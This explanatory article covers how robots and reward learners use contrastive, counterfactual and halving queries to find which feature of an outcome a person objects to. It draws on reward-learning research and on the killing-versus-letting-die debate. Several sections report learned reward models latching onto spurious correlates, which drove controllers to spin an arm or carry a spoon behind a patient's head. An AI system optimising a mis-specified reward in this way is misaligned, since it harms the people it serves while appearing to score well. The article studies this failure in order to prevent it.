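# Contrastive and counterfactual queries that reveal which feature a human objects to

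## Why one objection does not say what was wrong

Contrastive and counterfactual queries are questions that a learning machine asks a person to find out which feature of an outcome the person objects to. A contrastive query shows two scenes side by side with very little difference between them. A counterfactual query shows what the machine would have done if something about the scene had been different. Researchers in robotics and AI safety study these queries because ordinary feedback, such as a complaint or a preference, usually does not identify the feature, so the machine has to guess which one matters when it encounters a scene that nobody has judged.

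Suppose a household robot knocks a red vase off a shelf while dusting, and its owner objects because the vase broke. The robot can't tell from her objection alone that she minds the breakage. The vase is also no longer on the shelf, there was a loud crash, and the vase was red, like every other vase she has objected to so far.

The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its path. Breaking the vase is a side effect, a change to the world that is not part of the task. The designer can add a side-effect penalty, which reduces the robot's reward when it causes a change that people seem to mind. But the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every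 such disruption beforehand.

So the robot may have to learn the penalty from people. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), the robot starts by assuming that its actions have no side effects and asks a person to approve or disapprove of some of them. It treats a disapproved action as a severe side effect unless the person grades it as mild. A classifier then predicts the severity of actions that nobody has judged, and each prediction becomes a penalty of 0, 5 or 10, which the robot weighs against its task reward when it plans. The classifier can go wrong because it has to generalise from some feature, and several features may fit the labels equally well.

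### Four penalties that fit the same record

A feature is a describable property of a scene or behaviour that can take different values, such as whether a vase is broken or what colour it is. Suppose the robot's record shows that it knocked off and broke several red vases, and that the owner objected every time. The record also contains many runs in which the robot disturbed nothing, all of which the owner accepted. Each of the four penalties below subtracts one unit of reward for a single feature.

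| Penalty on | Red vase knocked off and broken (on record) | Intact red vase, moved quietly to another shelf | Blue vase knocked off and broken | Steel bowl dropped, undamaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking things | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Handling red things | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving things | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loud noise | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All four penalties match every judgement the owner has made. A robot with the redness penalty will leave red cushions alone and let blue vases fall. The penalties on breaking and on noise give the same result for both new vases and differ only for the steel bowl. Breaking is the target feature, the one the owner objects to. Redness, noise and displacement are spurious correlates, which are features that accompanied the target feature in the examples but that she does not mind.

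Nor are there only four candidates. Many methods score an outcome by adding up its features, each multiplied by a reward weight, a number saying how much the feature adds to or subtracts from the outcome's value. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, score driving this way, with seven features that include the car's speed and its distance from other cars. Written as costs for the vase, the record demands only that

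$$w_{\text{broken}} + w_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{moved}} + w_{\text{noise}} = 1.$$

Any split of the unit among the weights fits the record. The intact red vase then gets a penalty of $w_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{moved}}$ and the broken blue one gets $1 - w_{\text{red}}$, so the robot's behaviour towards both depends on which split it uses.

Amodei and colleagues considered penalising all change as a precaution and found it difficult to do well. A robot penalised for every departure from the room's initial state will also resist changes that other people make, and whether a spinning fan counts as a constant or a changing environment depends on how the designer represents the room. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh adopt a cautious rule under which the agent changes no feature unless it knows that the user permits it. They acknowledge that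 sometimes no plan satisfies the rule, and sometimes the only one that does is needlessly slow, so their agent asks the user which features it may change.

### What an answer tells the learner

In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) sorted a robot's possible questions into three types. A label query asks whether a shown outcome or behaviour is acceptable. A feature query asks about a feature, such as whether it matters or which values it may take. A demonstration query asks the person to show the desired behaviour in a given situation.

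The owner's objection amounts to a "no" to a label query that the robot never asked. Cakmak and Thomaz noted that such an answer applies to the whole motion, though only part of it may be at fault, and that asking about single steps helps. Those questions can show when the fault occurred, but not which feature the owner objected to, because the vase breaks, crashes and is red all in the same instant.

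To learn from answers that are sometimes mistaken, the robot needs an account of how people answer. The usual one is the noisily rational choice model, which assumes that people usually pick the better option and err more often when the options are close in value. In the form that Basu and colleagues use, a person who compares outcomes A and B with total rewards R(A) and R(B) picks A with probability

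$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

When the rationality coefficient β is zero, the person chooses at random, and mistakes become rarer as β increases. In a pilot with a few people judging simulated driving, Basu and colleagues estimated β at 1.6 on average for plain comparisons, and at 5.65 when each comparison came with a question about which feature was responsible.

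The value β = 1.6 belongs to the scale of their driving rewards, so it serves here only as an illustration. If A is an undisturbed room, with reward 0, and B is the broken red vase, with reward −1, the owner prefers A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.6), or about 0.83. This probability is the same under all four penalties in the table, because each subtracts one unit for B. A learner that updates by Bayes' rule multiplies its belief in each penalty by the probability of her answer under that penalty. The four factors are equal, so its relative beliefs don't change. Repeating the comparison with ten more red vases, or with a more careful owner (a higher β), would not change them either.

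### Reward models trained on ordinary preferences

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) systematically tested whether such coincidences disappear in messier, more realistic data. They trained reward models, networks that predict how highly a person would value a behaviour, for three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm's tip to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which a program used to mark the better run in each of 52,326 pairs. The team then trained one robot controller on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

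The reward models did very well on the usual check, ranking 93 to 98 per cent of unseen pairs correctly, but the controllers trained on them performed badly. They succeeded in 10 per cent of reaching runs, compared with 83 per cent for controllers trained on the true reward. The corresponding figures were 60 and 99 per cent for feeding, and 1 and 97 per cent for scratching. The learned reward scored the failing behaviour above the good one, so bad luck in training the controllers does not explain the failures. In the reaching task, it gave 45.0 to an arm that folded up and spun, and 3.4 to one trained to reach the target.

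The spinning arm resembles the red vase. High joint velocity happened to correlate slightly with high reward in the training runs, and the controller pushed velocity far beyond anything in them. When Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and velocities from the reward model's input, performance improved drastically. The spoon case is harder. Nearly all feeding runs approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to use the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. The two agree in front of the face, but past the mouth the signed distance keeps falling, so the robot carried the spoon behind the patient's head. Removing irrelevant inputs did not fix this, because distance was relevant and the model used it in the wrong form.

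That experiment used small networks and synthetic preferences, and it is a few years old. Later work has found the same fault in larger systems and added detail about when it arises. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) set up a problem very close to the vase one, in which a robot must pick up the larger of two cubes and the larger one is always red in training. An ordinary reward model ranked 98 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, but only 54 per cent when the colours were swapped. A model that worked from camera images fell from 83 to 17 per cent, far below guessing, which means it was mostly following colour.

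The swap did more damage in some settings than in others. On a pushing task with numerical inputs instead of images, it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. When Hwang and colleagues trained a single model on four tasks, with the larger cube red in two and blue in the other two, accuracy on the swapped picking task rose to 71 per cent, even without their remedy of stating a reason with each preference.

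Would more data of the same kind cure it? Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, answer no, for a simplified version of direct preference optimization, a common way to train language models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. While differences in score stay small, the weights w that training settles on satisfy

$$\Sigma w = c\,\mu,$$

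where μ is the average difference in features between the preferred and the rejected option, Σ holds the average products of those differences, and c is a positive constant. Both averages belong to the source of the examples. A larger sample estimates them more precisely and does not move them. Moya and colleagues prove that the solution "generically" puts some weight on spurious correlates if these differ on average between winners and losers, or vary together with the features that matter.

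Suppose the owner compares an undisturbed room with a broken vase 100 times and always prefers the undisturbed room. If all 100 vases are red, the equation has infinitely many solutions, as the table did. If 90 are red and 10 are blue, it has only one, which puts no weight on red, so the 10 blue vases are enough to separate colour from breaking. Now suppose the robot's camera misses one breakage in five, whatever the vase's colour. Solving again gives red twice the weight of breaking, because colour has become the more reliable sign that something broke. More examples from the same house will not change that ratio.

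Moya and colleagues also tested a language model on choices between hotels. In training, price, distance and rating were correlated with irrelevant facts such as lobby size. The model chose correctly 92 per cent of the time on similar data, 74 per cent when that correlation was suppressed, and 64 per cent when it was reversed.

Engineers can correct for a correlate they already know about, but the results are mixed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for language, including the leader of a standard benchmark. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data against that bias, penalised correct answers for being long. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a related hazard, in which fixing one bias redirects training pressure towards others that correlate with it. Engineers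 also have to identify the correlate first. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider this the main difficulty, because designers can hardly anticipate every pattern that a model might exploit.

### Letting the learner choose what varies

Ten blue vases helped the robot distinguish an objection to breakage from an objection to redness, which no number of red vases could do. The robot does not have to wait for such cases to turn up. It can pick a feature, arrange or depict a scene in which only that feature changes, and ask the owner about it. Suppose it shows her a broken blue vase beside an undisturbed room. With the same borrowed β, she prefers the room with probability 0.83 if she minds breakage and 0.5 if she minds only redness. Her answer therefore shifts the robot's belief between those two penalties, but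 it leaves breakage and noise tied.

Tien and colleagues similarly proposed asking people directly which features are spurious, though they had tried active data collection only in a preliminary way. The owner could in principle write out the whole list herself. Zhang and colleagues think that users mostly lack the time, patience or foresight for that, and that asking about every feature would be unbearably tedious, so they have the agent find the few worth her attention.

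## Scenes that differ in one feature, and what an answer proves

The broken blue vase and the undisturbed room differed in several ways at once, so the owner's answer could not show whether she objected to the breakage or the noise. A one-feature contrast is a pair of scenes that differ in only one candidate feature. To build one, the robot lists the features that might explain the objection, picks a base scene that the owner is already known to accept or reject, and changes one feature and nothing else. Then it asks the owner whether she accepts the changed scene.

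The candidate penalties for the vase are on breaking, redness, moving and noise. The robot needs to start from an accepted scene in which it handles something. Suppose it lifts a blue vase, dusts under it and silently puts it back on the same spot, and the owner is content. The robot then varies one feature of this scene at a time. If the vase is red instead, only a penalty on redness predicts an objection. If the blue vase cracks silently in the gripper and the robot leaves the pieces where the vase stood, only a penalty on breaking predicts one. Putting the intact blue vase silently on the windowsill tests moving, and banging it down in its usual place tests noise.

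All of these are addition contrasts, because they start from an accepted scene and add one feature. A removal contrast starts from the scene she objected to, the red vase smashed on the floor, and removes one feature. The robot might ask about a blue vase that fell and smashed in the same way, or about a red one that fell with the same crash but didn't break.

If exactly one feature causes the objection, the robot can find it either by adding features or by removing them. If several are involved, her answers support only the narrower conclusions below, where F is the feature the robot changed.

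| | She objects | She accepts |
|---|---|---|
| F added to an accepted scene | F is enough for an objection in that setting | F is not enough in that setting, though it may matter in combination |
| F removed from the scene objected to | The remaining features are enough without F, though F may matter too | The objection depended on F, given the remaining features |

The table also applies only if she answers without error. Suppose the robot instead shows her the intact and the cracked blue vase and makes her choose. With the same β as before, she picks the intact vase with probability 0.83 if she minds breakage and 0.5 if she values both scenes equally. If she picks it, a robot that began undecided becomes only 62 per cent sure that she minds. Even if she never made errors, one choice could raise that to at most 67 per cent, because an indifferent person picks the intact vase half the time.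 The robot could become surer than that if she were also allowed to answer "equal".

### Two objections that mislead the robot

Suppose the owner minds breakage and also minds loud noise, and either is enough to make her object.

| Vase broken | Loud crash | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | objects |
| no | yes | objects |
| yes | no | objects |
| no | no | accepts |

The robot starts from the top row. If it removes only the breakage, she still objects to the crash, and if it removes only the crash, she still objects to the broken vase. Her objection is overdetermined, meaning that it has more than one sufficient cause. A robot that treats a feature as irrelevant because she still objects without it will dismiss both features and keep breaking vases. Adding either feature to the bottom row would have exposed the mistake, as would removing both at once.

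Additions have their own blind spot. Suppose she minds breakage only when the broken thing is hers.

| Vase broken | Vase is hers | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | objects |
| yes | no | accepts |
| no | yes | accepts |
| no | no | accepts |

The robot starts from the bottom row, with an old vase that a neighbour left out for recycling. It changes the scene so that the vase is broken, and she doesn't object. It then goes back to the intact vase and changes the scene so that she owns it, and she doesn't object to that either. She would object to both changes together. If the robot had started from an intact vase that she owned, she would have objected when it added breakage, so the result depends on which accepted scene the robot starts from.

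Removals from the top row do find both features, but they invite a different error. A robot that gives each feature its own cost will charge itself for dusting her intact vase, which she accepts. With B for broken and O for hers, each equal to 1 or 0, the penalty needs a term for the combination:

$$P = w_B B + w_O O + w_{BO}\,B\,O.$$

Her verdicts fit $w_B = w_O = 0$ and $w_{BO} = 1$. Modeling the owner who minds either breakage or noise also requires a combined term if a noisy breakage is no worse to her than a silent one. Breakage and noise then each add one unit to her objection, and the combined term subtracts one when both occur.

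Catching every such pattern takes many questions. With k yes-or-no features there are 2^k possible scenes, which is 16 for four features and 1,024 for ten. If each feature adds a fixed penalty regardless of the others, it is enough to ask about one accepted scene and k scenes that each add one feature to it. If any combination can have its own effect, her verdicts on all the scenes but one don't determine her verdict on the last. If features interact at most in pairs and she can put a number on how bad each scene is, 1 + k + k(k−1)/2 well-chosen scenes determine all the weights, which is 11 scenes for four features and 56 for ten. Choosing questions well can lower the number further, but the robot has to assume something about which interactions are possible.

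### Rachels, Kagan and the matched pair in ethics

Moral philosophers have argued for fifty years over what one matched pair of cases can prove. Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, asked whether killing is in itself worse than letting die. At the time, the American Medical Association condemned mercy killing but allowed dying patients or their families to stop extraordinary treatment. Rachels described two men who would each inherit money if his six-year-old cousin died. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push him back under if necessary.

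Rachels insisted that the cases be exactly alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets die, since otherwise nobody could be confident that this explained a difference in the verdicts. He judged that Jones behaved no better than Smith, and concluded that the "bare difference" between killing and letting die makes no moral difference, whether the person is a doctor or a murderer.

He also attributed the common belief that killing is worse than letting die to what amounts to a spurious correlation. Most killings that people hear about have a vile motive such as greed, while the cases of letting die they hear about involve doctors acting from compassion, so they blame the act of killing for what is bad about the motive.

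Rachels's pair works like a removal contrast. It removes the killing from Smith's crime, and the condemnation remains. As with the owner who minds both breakage and noise, the result has two possible explanations. Killing may carry no weight, or wanting a child dead for money may be enough for condemnation by itself.

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticized inferring a general rule from one pair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he argues that this inference requires any factor that matters at all to make a difference in every matched pair. That requirement assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from its factors, which Kagan calls the Additive Assumption. He notes that another pair, matched just as well, could make killing seem far worse than letting die. If one pair were enough for a general rule,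 the two pairs together would prove that killing both is and is not worse. He also asks why the factors should add rather than, for example, multiply. The owner who minds breakage only of her own things is a case of multiplying, because breakage has no effect when ownership is zero.

Räsänen and Häyry's *Fifty years of killing and letting die* illustrates the problem with two pairs of cases that involve no deaths. In the first, Anna's young son asks whether his drawing of a polar bear looks good. It looks like a three-legged dog, but she says yes. Bella, in the same position, says nothing, and her son is just as happy. Anna seems to have done nothing worse than Bella. In the second pair, a patient asks his doctor whether he should drink colloidal silver, which could harm him. Clara says nothing, while Dana, in the same position, tells him it is perfectly safe. Dana seems worse than Clara,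 although this pair also differs only in whether the person lies or stays silent.

Their explanation is that silence was permissible in front of the drawing and impermissible in the surgery. By the same reasoning, Rachels's pair shows at most that killing is no worse than letting die where letting die is wrong, but his argument about euthanasia needed the result for cases where letting die is permissible. This objection is strong, and it also applies to the robot. A verdict on breakage in one base scene is evidence about similar scenes, and the robot needs some reason to extend it further.

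The method still has defenders. *Killing, letting die and the bare difference argument* (1996) holds that a well-matched pair can reasonably establish the general claim. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, makes a narrower reply to Kagan, which is that only a naive form of additivity is at fault. He uses a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Naive additivity says that the value of "X and Y" is the value of X plus the value of Y, which leaves no room for such a reversal. It is also absurd. Let Y be X itself, and the value of X has to equal twice the value of X, so everything is worth zero. The rule goes wrong by counting whatever X and Y share twice. Brown's corrected rule is

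$$v(X \cap Y) = v(X) + v(\bar{X} \cup Y),$$

where $\bar{X} \cup Y$ means "either not X, or Y", the part of the conjunction that does not overlap with X. This rule allows the Kantian view. It does not, however, bring back the inference from one pair to a general weight, because the difference that happiness makes can still depend on virtue. The robot's designer can make a similar repair by listing "a broken thing that belongs to her" as a feature in its own right. The penalty becomes a plain sum again, but the robot now has one more feature to discover for every combination that matters.

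Other critics doubt that Smith and Jones were a matched pair. Scott Hill argued in 2018, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that Jones could choose between killing and letting die, while Smith never had the option of merely letting die. Hill added a man who finds his cousin drowning and insists on killing him himself, which seems worse than what either Smith or Jones did. So a person may also be objecting to an act because of what the agent could have done instead. For example, an owner may judge a broken vase differently if the robot had plenty of room to go round it.

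Frances Kamm and Warren Quinn raise a further difficulty, that a pair can tie on one question but not on another. Kamm thinks that if a culprit's death would bring the child back, it would be permissible to kill Smith for this purpose but not Jones. Quinn holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, although an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting-die may be equally bad. The distinction matters for a side-effect penalty, which sets how much task reward must be at stake before the robot may break something. Setting the penalty is a question about justification, while "do you object to this?" is closer to a question about blame. Someone who objects to two scenes equally might still give up more to prevent one of them.

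### Calibrated features: asking about one feature in two contexts

A robot can ask about interactions between features instead of assuming there are none. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) developed a way to do this for a robot arm in a kitchen. The arm may pass over a cold stove but should keep its distance from a hot one. They argue that the person's preference for safety is the same in both cases and that the heat changes only how much the distance matters.

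Their method starts from an ordinary feature φ, such as the distance to the stove, scaled from 0 to 1. A small neural network takes φ and the whole state of the scene s and produces a calibrated feature φ′, also between 0 and 1. When the stove is off, for example, every distance should give the same value. The reward in their experiments is a weighted sum of the calibrated features,

$$R(s) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\phi'_i\big(\phi_i(s), s\big),$$

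so the reward weights θ hold what the person prefers and each φ′ holds how the context changes what a feature is worth.

To train φ′, the robot shows a person two states and asks in which one it better respects a named feature, given the context. If the feature is distance to a laptop, the person would choose an empty mug near the laptop over a full one. If it is distance to a stove that is off in both states, the person would call the two states equal. The "equal" answers show the network which parts of the scene don't affect the feature, and each one counts ten times as much in training as an ordinary choice.

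The two states come from a random draw and can differ in the arm's position, the heat and other features, so they are not strictly one-feature contrasts. Only the feature named in the question stays the same, so the method relies on people to ignore the other differences.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people with known preferences. In each three-feature task, the arm carried a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness or a utensil of varying sharpness. The rival systems learned from ordinary preference questions, some from a single reward and others from up to 50 different ones. Every system was trained on 100 questions in its first stage, or 300 when context affected all three features. Each system then learned new rewards from a handful of ordinary preference questions and predicted which of two unseen states the simulated person would prefer.

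After five of those questions, calibrated features beat the best rival method by 6 to 15 percentage points when context affected one feature. The largest gap was 80 against 65 per cent, for a block carried near a stove. When context affected all three features, the lead was 4 to 9 points. The smaller lead is probably the fairer comparison, because in the one-feature tests the researchers assumed that the user could say which feature depended on context. All 100 questions therefore went to that feature, while the rival methods had to infer it from general preferences.

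In the simulations, the networks also did not properly learn that distance stops mattering when the stove is off or the cup is empty, a failure one would expect from the ownership table. Heat and fullness varied continuously, so randomly drawn pairs rarely included the scenes that reveal this interaction, such as one with the stove completely off. The team suggests choosing the pairs actively instead.

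Twelve people then taught the robot their own preferences about how far its arm should be from a stove and how far a sharp or blunt utensil should be from a person. They answered 100 questions for each preference, which the researchers expected to take eight to ten minutes. Afterwards, each participant rated four unlabelled models on a scale from 4 to 28, without knowing how many answers had been used to train each one.

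| Answers used for training | Average rating (4 to 28) | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uncalibrated feature) | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 22.7 | 1.8 |

Most of the benefit came from the first 50 answers. The study had no record of what each person truly wanted, so the ratings measure satisfaction, not accuracy. The researchers also told participants which aspect of the context to teach, such as the stove's heat, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice an interaction that nobody had pointed out.

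The participants differed in the interaction they wanted. For the utensil, six shared a general rule that sharper things should stay further away, and the other six described five variations on it. One participant wanted a zone of personal space that no utensil should enter, however blunt. For the stove, seven agreed on a general rule and five had their own versions. A robot can start by assuming the common rule, but it still has to ask, because about half the participants departed from that rule.

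### Features that come as a package

The silent crack in the gripper was a convenient example. A vase that shatters makes a noise and leaves shards, and the robot can't undo one of these effects without the others. But it can sometimes separate them physically, by putting a thick rug under the shelf or by playing a recording of a crash with no vase. A still picture removes the sound from every scene, and an image editor can remove the shards.

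When features can't be separated, Hill's *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology* offers a looser standard for a matched pair. The two cases may differ in other ways as long as every further difference is due to the one under test. By this standard, a whole vase and a shattered one make a fair pair, even though the shattering also produces a crash and shards. The owner's answer then applies to breakage together with everything it causes. This may be enough for the robot, because if breakage and shards go together in every scene it will meet, penalising either produces the same behaviour. But a dropped steel bowl makes noise without breaking, so the robot has to find a way to ask about noise separately.

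Moving the vase raises a subtler version of the same problem, because the vase has to end up somewhere. If she objects to the windowsill, she may be thinking of the draught or the cat. Asking about two or three other places would distinguish an objection to moving the vase from an objection to the windowsill.

People may also react to the editing itself. If a picture shows a shattered vase on a spotless floor, the owner might assume that somebody has already swept up, and judge the scene more kindly than she would judge a real breakage. Hill raises a related worry about matched pairs in which a coin toss decides who kills and who lets die. He argues that emphasising luck makes two acts seem alike whether or not they are, so we learn nothing from the verdict "equally bad". A robot could check whether editing distorts the owner's answers by using a feature that it already knows she minds. If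 she stops objecting to that feature in an edited scene, the robot should give little weight to her other answers about scenes edited in the same way.

Edits made for clarity can also introduce new correlates. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues gave the utensils different colours so that participants would notice which one the arm was holding. The colours did no harm in their study because the network's numerical inputs did not include colour. A network trained on the pictures could have learned to treat colour as a sign of sharpness.

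Finally, the target feature may not be on the robot's list. If nobody thought to list ownership, and everything in the house belongs to the owner, every contrast holds ownership fixed by accident. The robot learns that breakage is bad and later refuses to crush bottles for recycling. Two questions can expose some of these gaps. The robot can undo every listed feature in a scene the owner objects to and ask whether she still objects. It can also add every listed feature to a scene she accepts and ask whether she still accepts it. If she answers yes to either question, the list is missing something. But neither question can reveal that ownership is missing in that house, because every vase the robot could show her is hers.

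Calibrated features also depend on such a list, since the method needs base features that people can understand. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest that language models could write them. Their participants sometimes named a missing condition without help. When asked how the stove's heat should affect the arm's distance, one wrote that the hand should stay further from a hotter stove "except when there's a spatula in hand".

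## Choosing which feature to ask about

A robot with a list of candidate features must decide which to ask about first. Take two scenes that differ in eight ways. In the scene the owner accepts, the robot quietly dusts an intact blue vase that a neighbour left out for recycling. In the scene she objects to, the vase is red, broken, on the floor, and her own. There was also a loud crash, water has spilled, it is evening, and the window is open. Assume for now that exactly one of these differences causes her objection and that she always answers correctly.

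The robot could add each difference to the accepted scene on its own. With luck, she objects to the first one. If she accepts the first seven, the eighth must be the cause, so the robot never needs more than seven questions. When all eight are equally likely, the average is

$$\frac{1+2+3+4+5+6+7+7}{8} = 4.375.$$

### Halving the differences

The robot can find the cause in fewer questions if it adds half of the differences at once. If she objects to a scene with the first four of the eight differences, the cause is among those four; otherwise it is among the other four. A second question leaves two candidates, and a third leaves one. No method can guarantee finding the cause in two questions, because two yes-or-no answers have only four possible outcomes, too few to distinguish eight candidates. The saving grows with the number of differences. For 64, halving takes six questions, while testing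 them one at a time can take 63.

Medical screening uses a similar method. In *Group Testing*, Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019) trace it to Robert Dorfman, who in 1943 proposed a cheaper way for the US army to screen conscripts for syphilis. A laboratory mixes blood from many soldiers and tests the mixture. A negative result clears all of them, and a positive one means at least one is infected. Later researchers added repeated halving, which finds all k infected people among n in about k log₂ n tests, even if k is unknown beforehand. Pooling only helps when infections are rare. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that if k is at least 0.369n, no procedure that has to be certain beats testing everyone individually. Three causes among eight features would exceed that limit.

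A mixture tests positive if it contains at least one infected sample, so the method suits an owner who objects whenever at least one bad feature is present. It fails when an owner minds breakage only of her own things. Suppose the robot adds the first four differences, including the breakage. She accepts, because the vase isn't hers. The robot concludes that the cause is among the last four, so it removes the first four and adds the spilled water and her ownership. She accepts again, because her vase is intact. The robot then tries the evening alone, and she accepts that too. By elimination, it wrongly concludes that she objects to the open window.

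The robot can avoid this mistake by leaving earlier differences in place. It lines up nine scenes, from scene 0, which she accepts, to scene 8, which she objects to. Each scene keeps all the differences of the one before and adds the next on the list. The robot starts with scenes 0 and 8 and asks about a scene halfway between them. The middle scene then replaces whichever of the two got the same verdict, and the robot repeats the process with the new pair. Her verdicts on the two scenes therefore always differ, and the gap keeps halving until the scenes are neighbours.

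Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon (2019), in *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries*, call this procedure folklore. It needs at most log₂ n questions, rounded up, for n differences. In their field, a membership query asks whether a given case belongs to a category, here the scenes she accepts. The two neighbouring scenes differ in only one feature and get opposite verdicts, so that feature matters in that setting. This holds however her preferences combine features, even if her verdicts switch several times along the row.

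Three owners would answer as follows.

| What she objects to | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Feature found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakage | Scene 4: objects | Scene 2: accepts | Scene 3: objects | Breakage |
| Breakage or noise, either alone | Scene 4: objects | Scene 2: accepts | Scene 3: objects | Breakage |
| Breakage of her own things | Scene 4: accepts | Scene 6: objects | Scene 5: accepts | Her ownership |

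Each search finds a feature that matters, but only one. The robot can't distinguish the owner who minds only breakage from the one who also minds noise, because they give identical answers. If the crash came before the breakage in the row, the search would find noise for the second owner instead. For the owner who minds breakage of only her own things, the search finds ownership, but the robot would be wrong to conclude that she objects to every scene with one of her vases.

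The robot can look for a second cause by taking the breakage out of scene 8 and asking again. If she still objects, it searches the other seven differences in the same way. It can also look for a difference that combines with ownership to cause the objection. For this search, it keeps ownership and drops the evening and the window, since she objected to scene 6 without them. It then asks about her own vase with none of the other differences, which she accepts. It adds the first five differences back by halving and finds breakage in two questions. A final question confirms that she objects to a scene with only ownership and breakage. The whole search takes seven questions.

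That barely improves on removing each of the eight differences from scene 8 in turn, which takes eight questions and also finds both features. But with 64 differences, the halving search takes at most 14 questions, while removing them one at a time takes 64.

Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues (2020), in *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition*, use a similar search to learn the rules behind problems such as timetables. Their program shows the user a complete example and, if the user rejects it, asks about parts of it. The user only has to answer yes or no. The number of questions needed to find the variables involved in one violated rule grows with the logarithm of the example's size. Bessiere and colleagues note that the program can skip this search if the user can point to the faulty variables.

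Software engineers do much the same with programs that crash. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes *delta debugging*, which splits a failing input into pieces and tests each piece alone, then tests the input with each piece missing. It keeps any smaller version that still fails, and if none does, it splits the input into smaller pieces. Engineers can run thousands of these tests on a program, but nobody could ask the owner that many questions.

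All these searches start from a known failure, which is a large advantage. Bshouty and Costa (2017) point out in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* that a learner without one may need at least 2^d questions if d features can interact. If the owner objects to only one combination, a robot that has never seen her complain may have to try them all. Her original complaint gives it that combination without any questions. It doesn't reveal any other combinations she would object to, so learning everything that matters to her can still take many questions.

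### Mistaken answers

One wrong answer sends a halving search into the wrong half of the remaining features, and the basic method never rechecks the half it discarded. If each answer is independently right 90 per cent of the time, three answers in a row are all right with probability 0.9³, or about 73 per cent.

The robot could ask each question three times and go with the majority. The majority is right with probability

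$$0.9^3 + 3(0.9^2)(0.1) = 0.972,$$

and all three majorities are right with probability 0.972³, or 92 per cent. This takes nine questions, but the robot can save some of them. If the first two answers agree, a third can't change the majority, so it needs to ask a third time only when they disagree, which happens 18 per cent of the time. The average then falls to about 6.5 questions for the same accuracy.

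A more efficient method keeps a running likelihood for every candidate instead of ruling out half of them after each answer. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes one such algorithm, by Ben-Or and Hassidim. Here, each answer multiplies the likelihood of the features it fits by 0.9 and of the others by 0.1. After three questions, the leading feature has a probability of 73 per cent, three others have 8 per cent each, and the remaining four share less than 3 per cent. The robot can use a fourth question to test the leading feature by adding it alone to the accepted scene. If the owner objects, as she will about two times in three, that feature's probability rises to 96 per cent. If she accepts, the robot can ask about the next three.

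These calculations assume that errors are independent, so asking the same question again gives a fresh chance of a correct answer. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) makes the same assumption in its guarantee for majority voting. Teh and Goldberg (2026) also make it in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, when they allow for mistaken answers about which versions of an AI system people accept. They call error-free answers an idealised baseline for human reviewers, who may be unsure about cases close to the limit of what they accept.

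Errors of 10 per cent are realistic, at least for difficult moral choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed at least three sessions. Six of the comparisons were repeated twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. On average, participants changed their answer to the same comparison 6 to 20 per cent of the time. In an earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), only 5 of 52 people answered every repeated question consistently. On controversial cases, individual consistency ranged from 50 to 100 per cent.

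The assumption that errors are independent is harder to defend. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's answers in each session and found that the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from people changing how they decide, and for them the latest answer may be a better guide than the majority answer. The owner might also misread a picture, for example by mistaking a shadow for a crack, and repeat the error each time she sees it. If half of her errors repeat in this way and the other half are independent, nine questions give 84 per cent accuracy instead of 92. If all of them repeat, accuracy stays at 73 per cent. The robot would do better to ask about the same feature with a different vase or from a different angle.

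The kidney study suggests that the difficulty of judging a scene with several changes at once depends less on the number of changes than on whether they conflict. In the study's most stable comparisons, the patients differed on all eight features, but seven of the features favoured the same patient. Answers were less stable when the features conflicted. A halving search should therefore be reasonably safe if every difference is a possible harm, and less so if some are improvements, such as a cleaner shelf beside a broken vase.

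### Asking only what could change the plan

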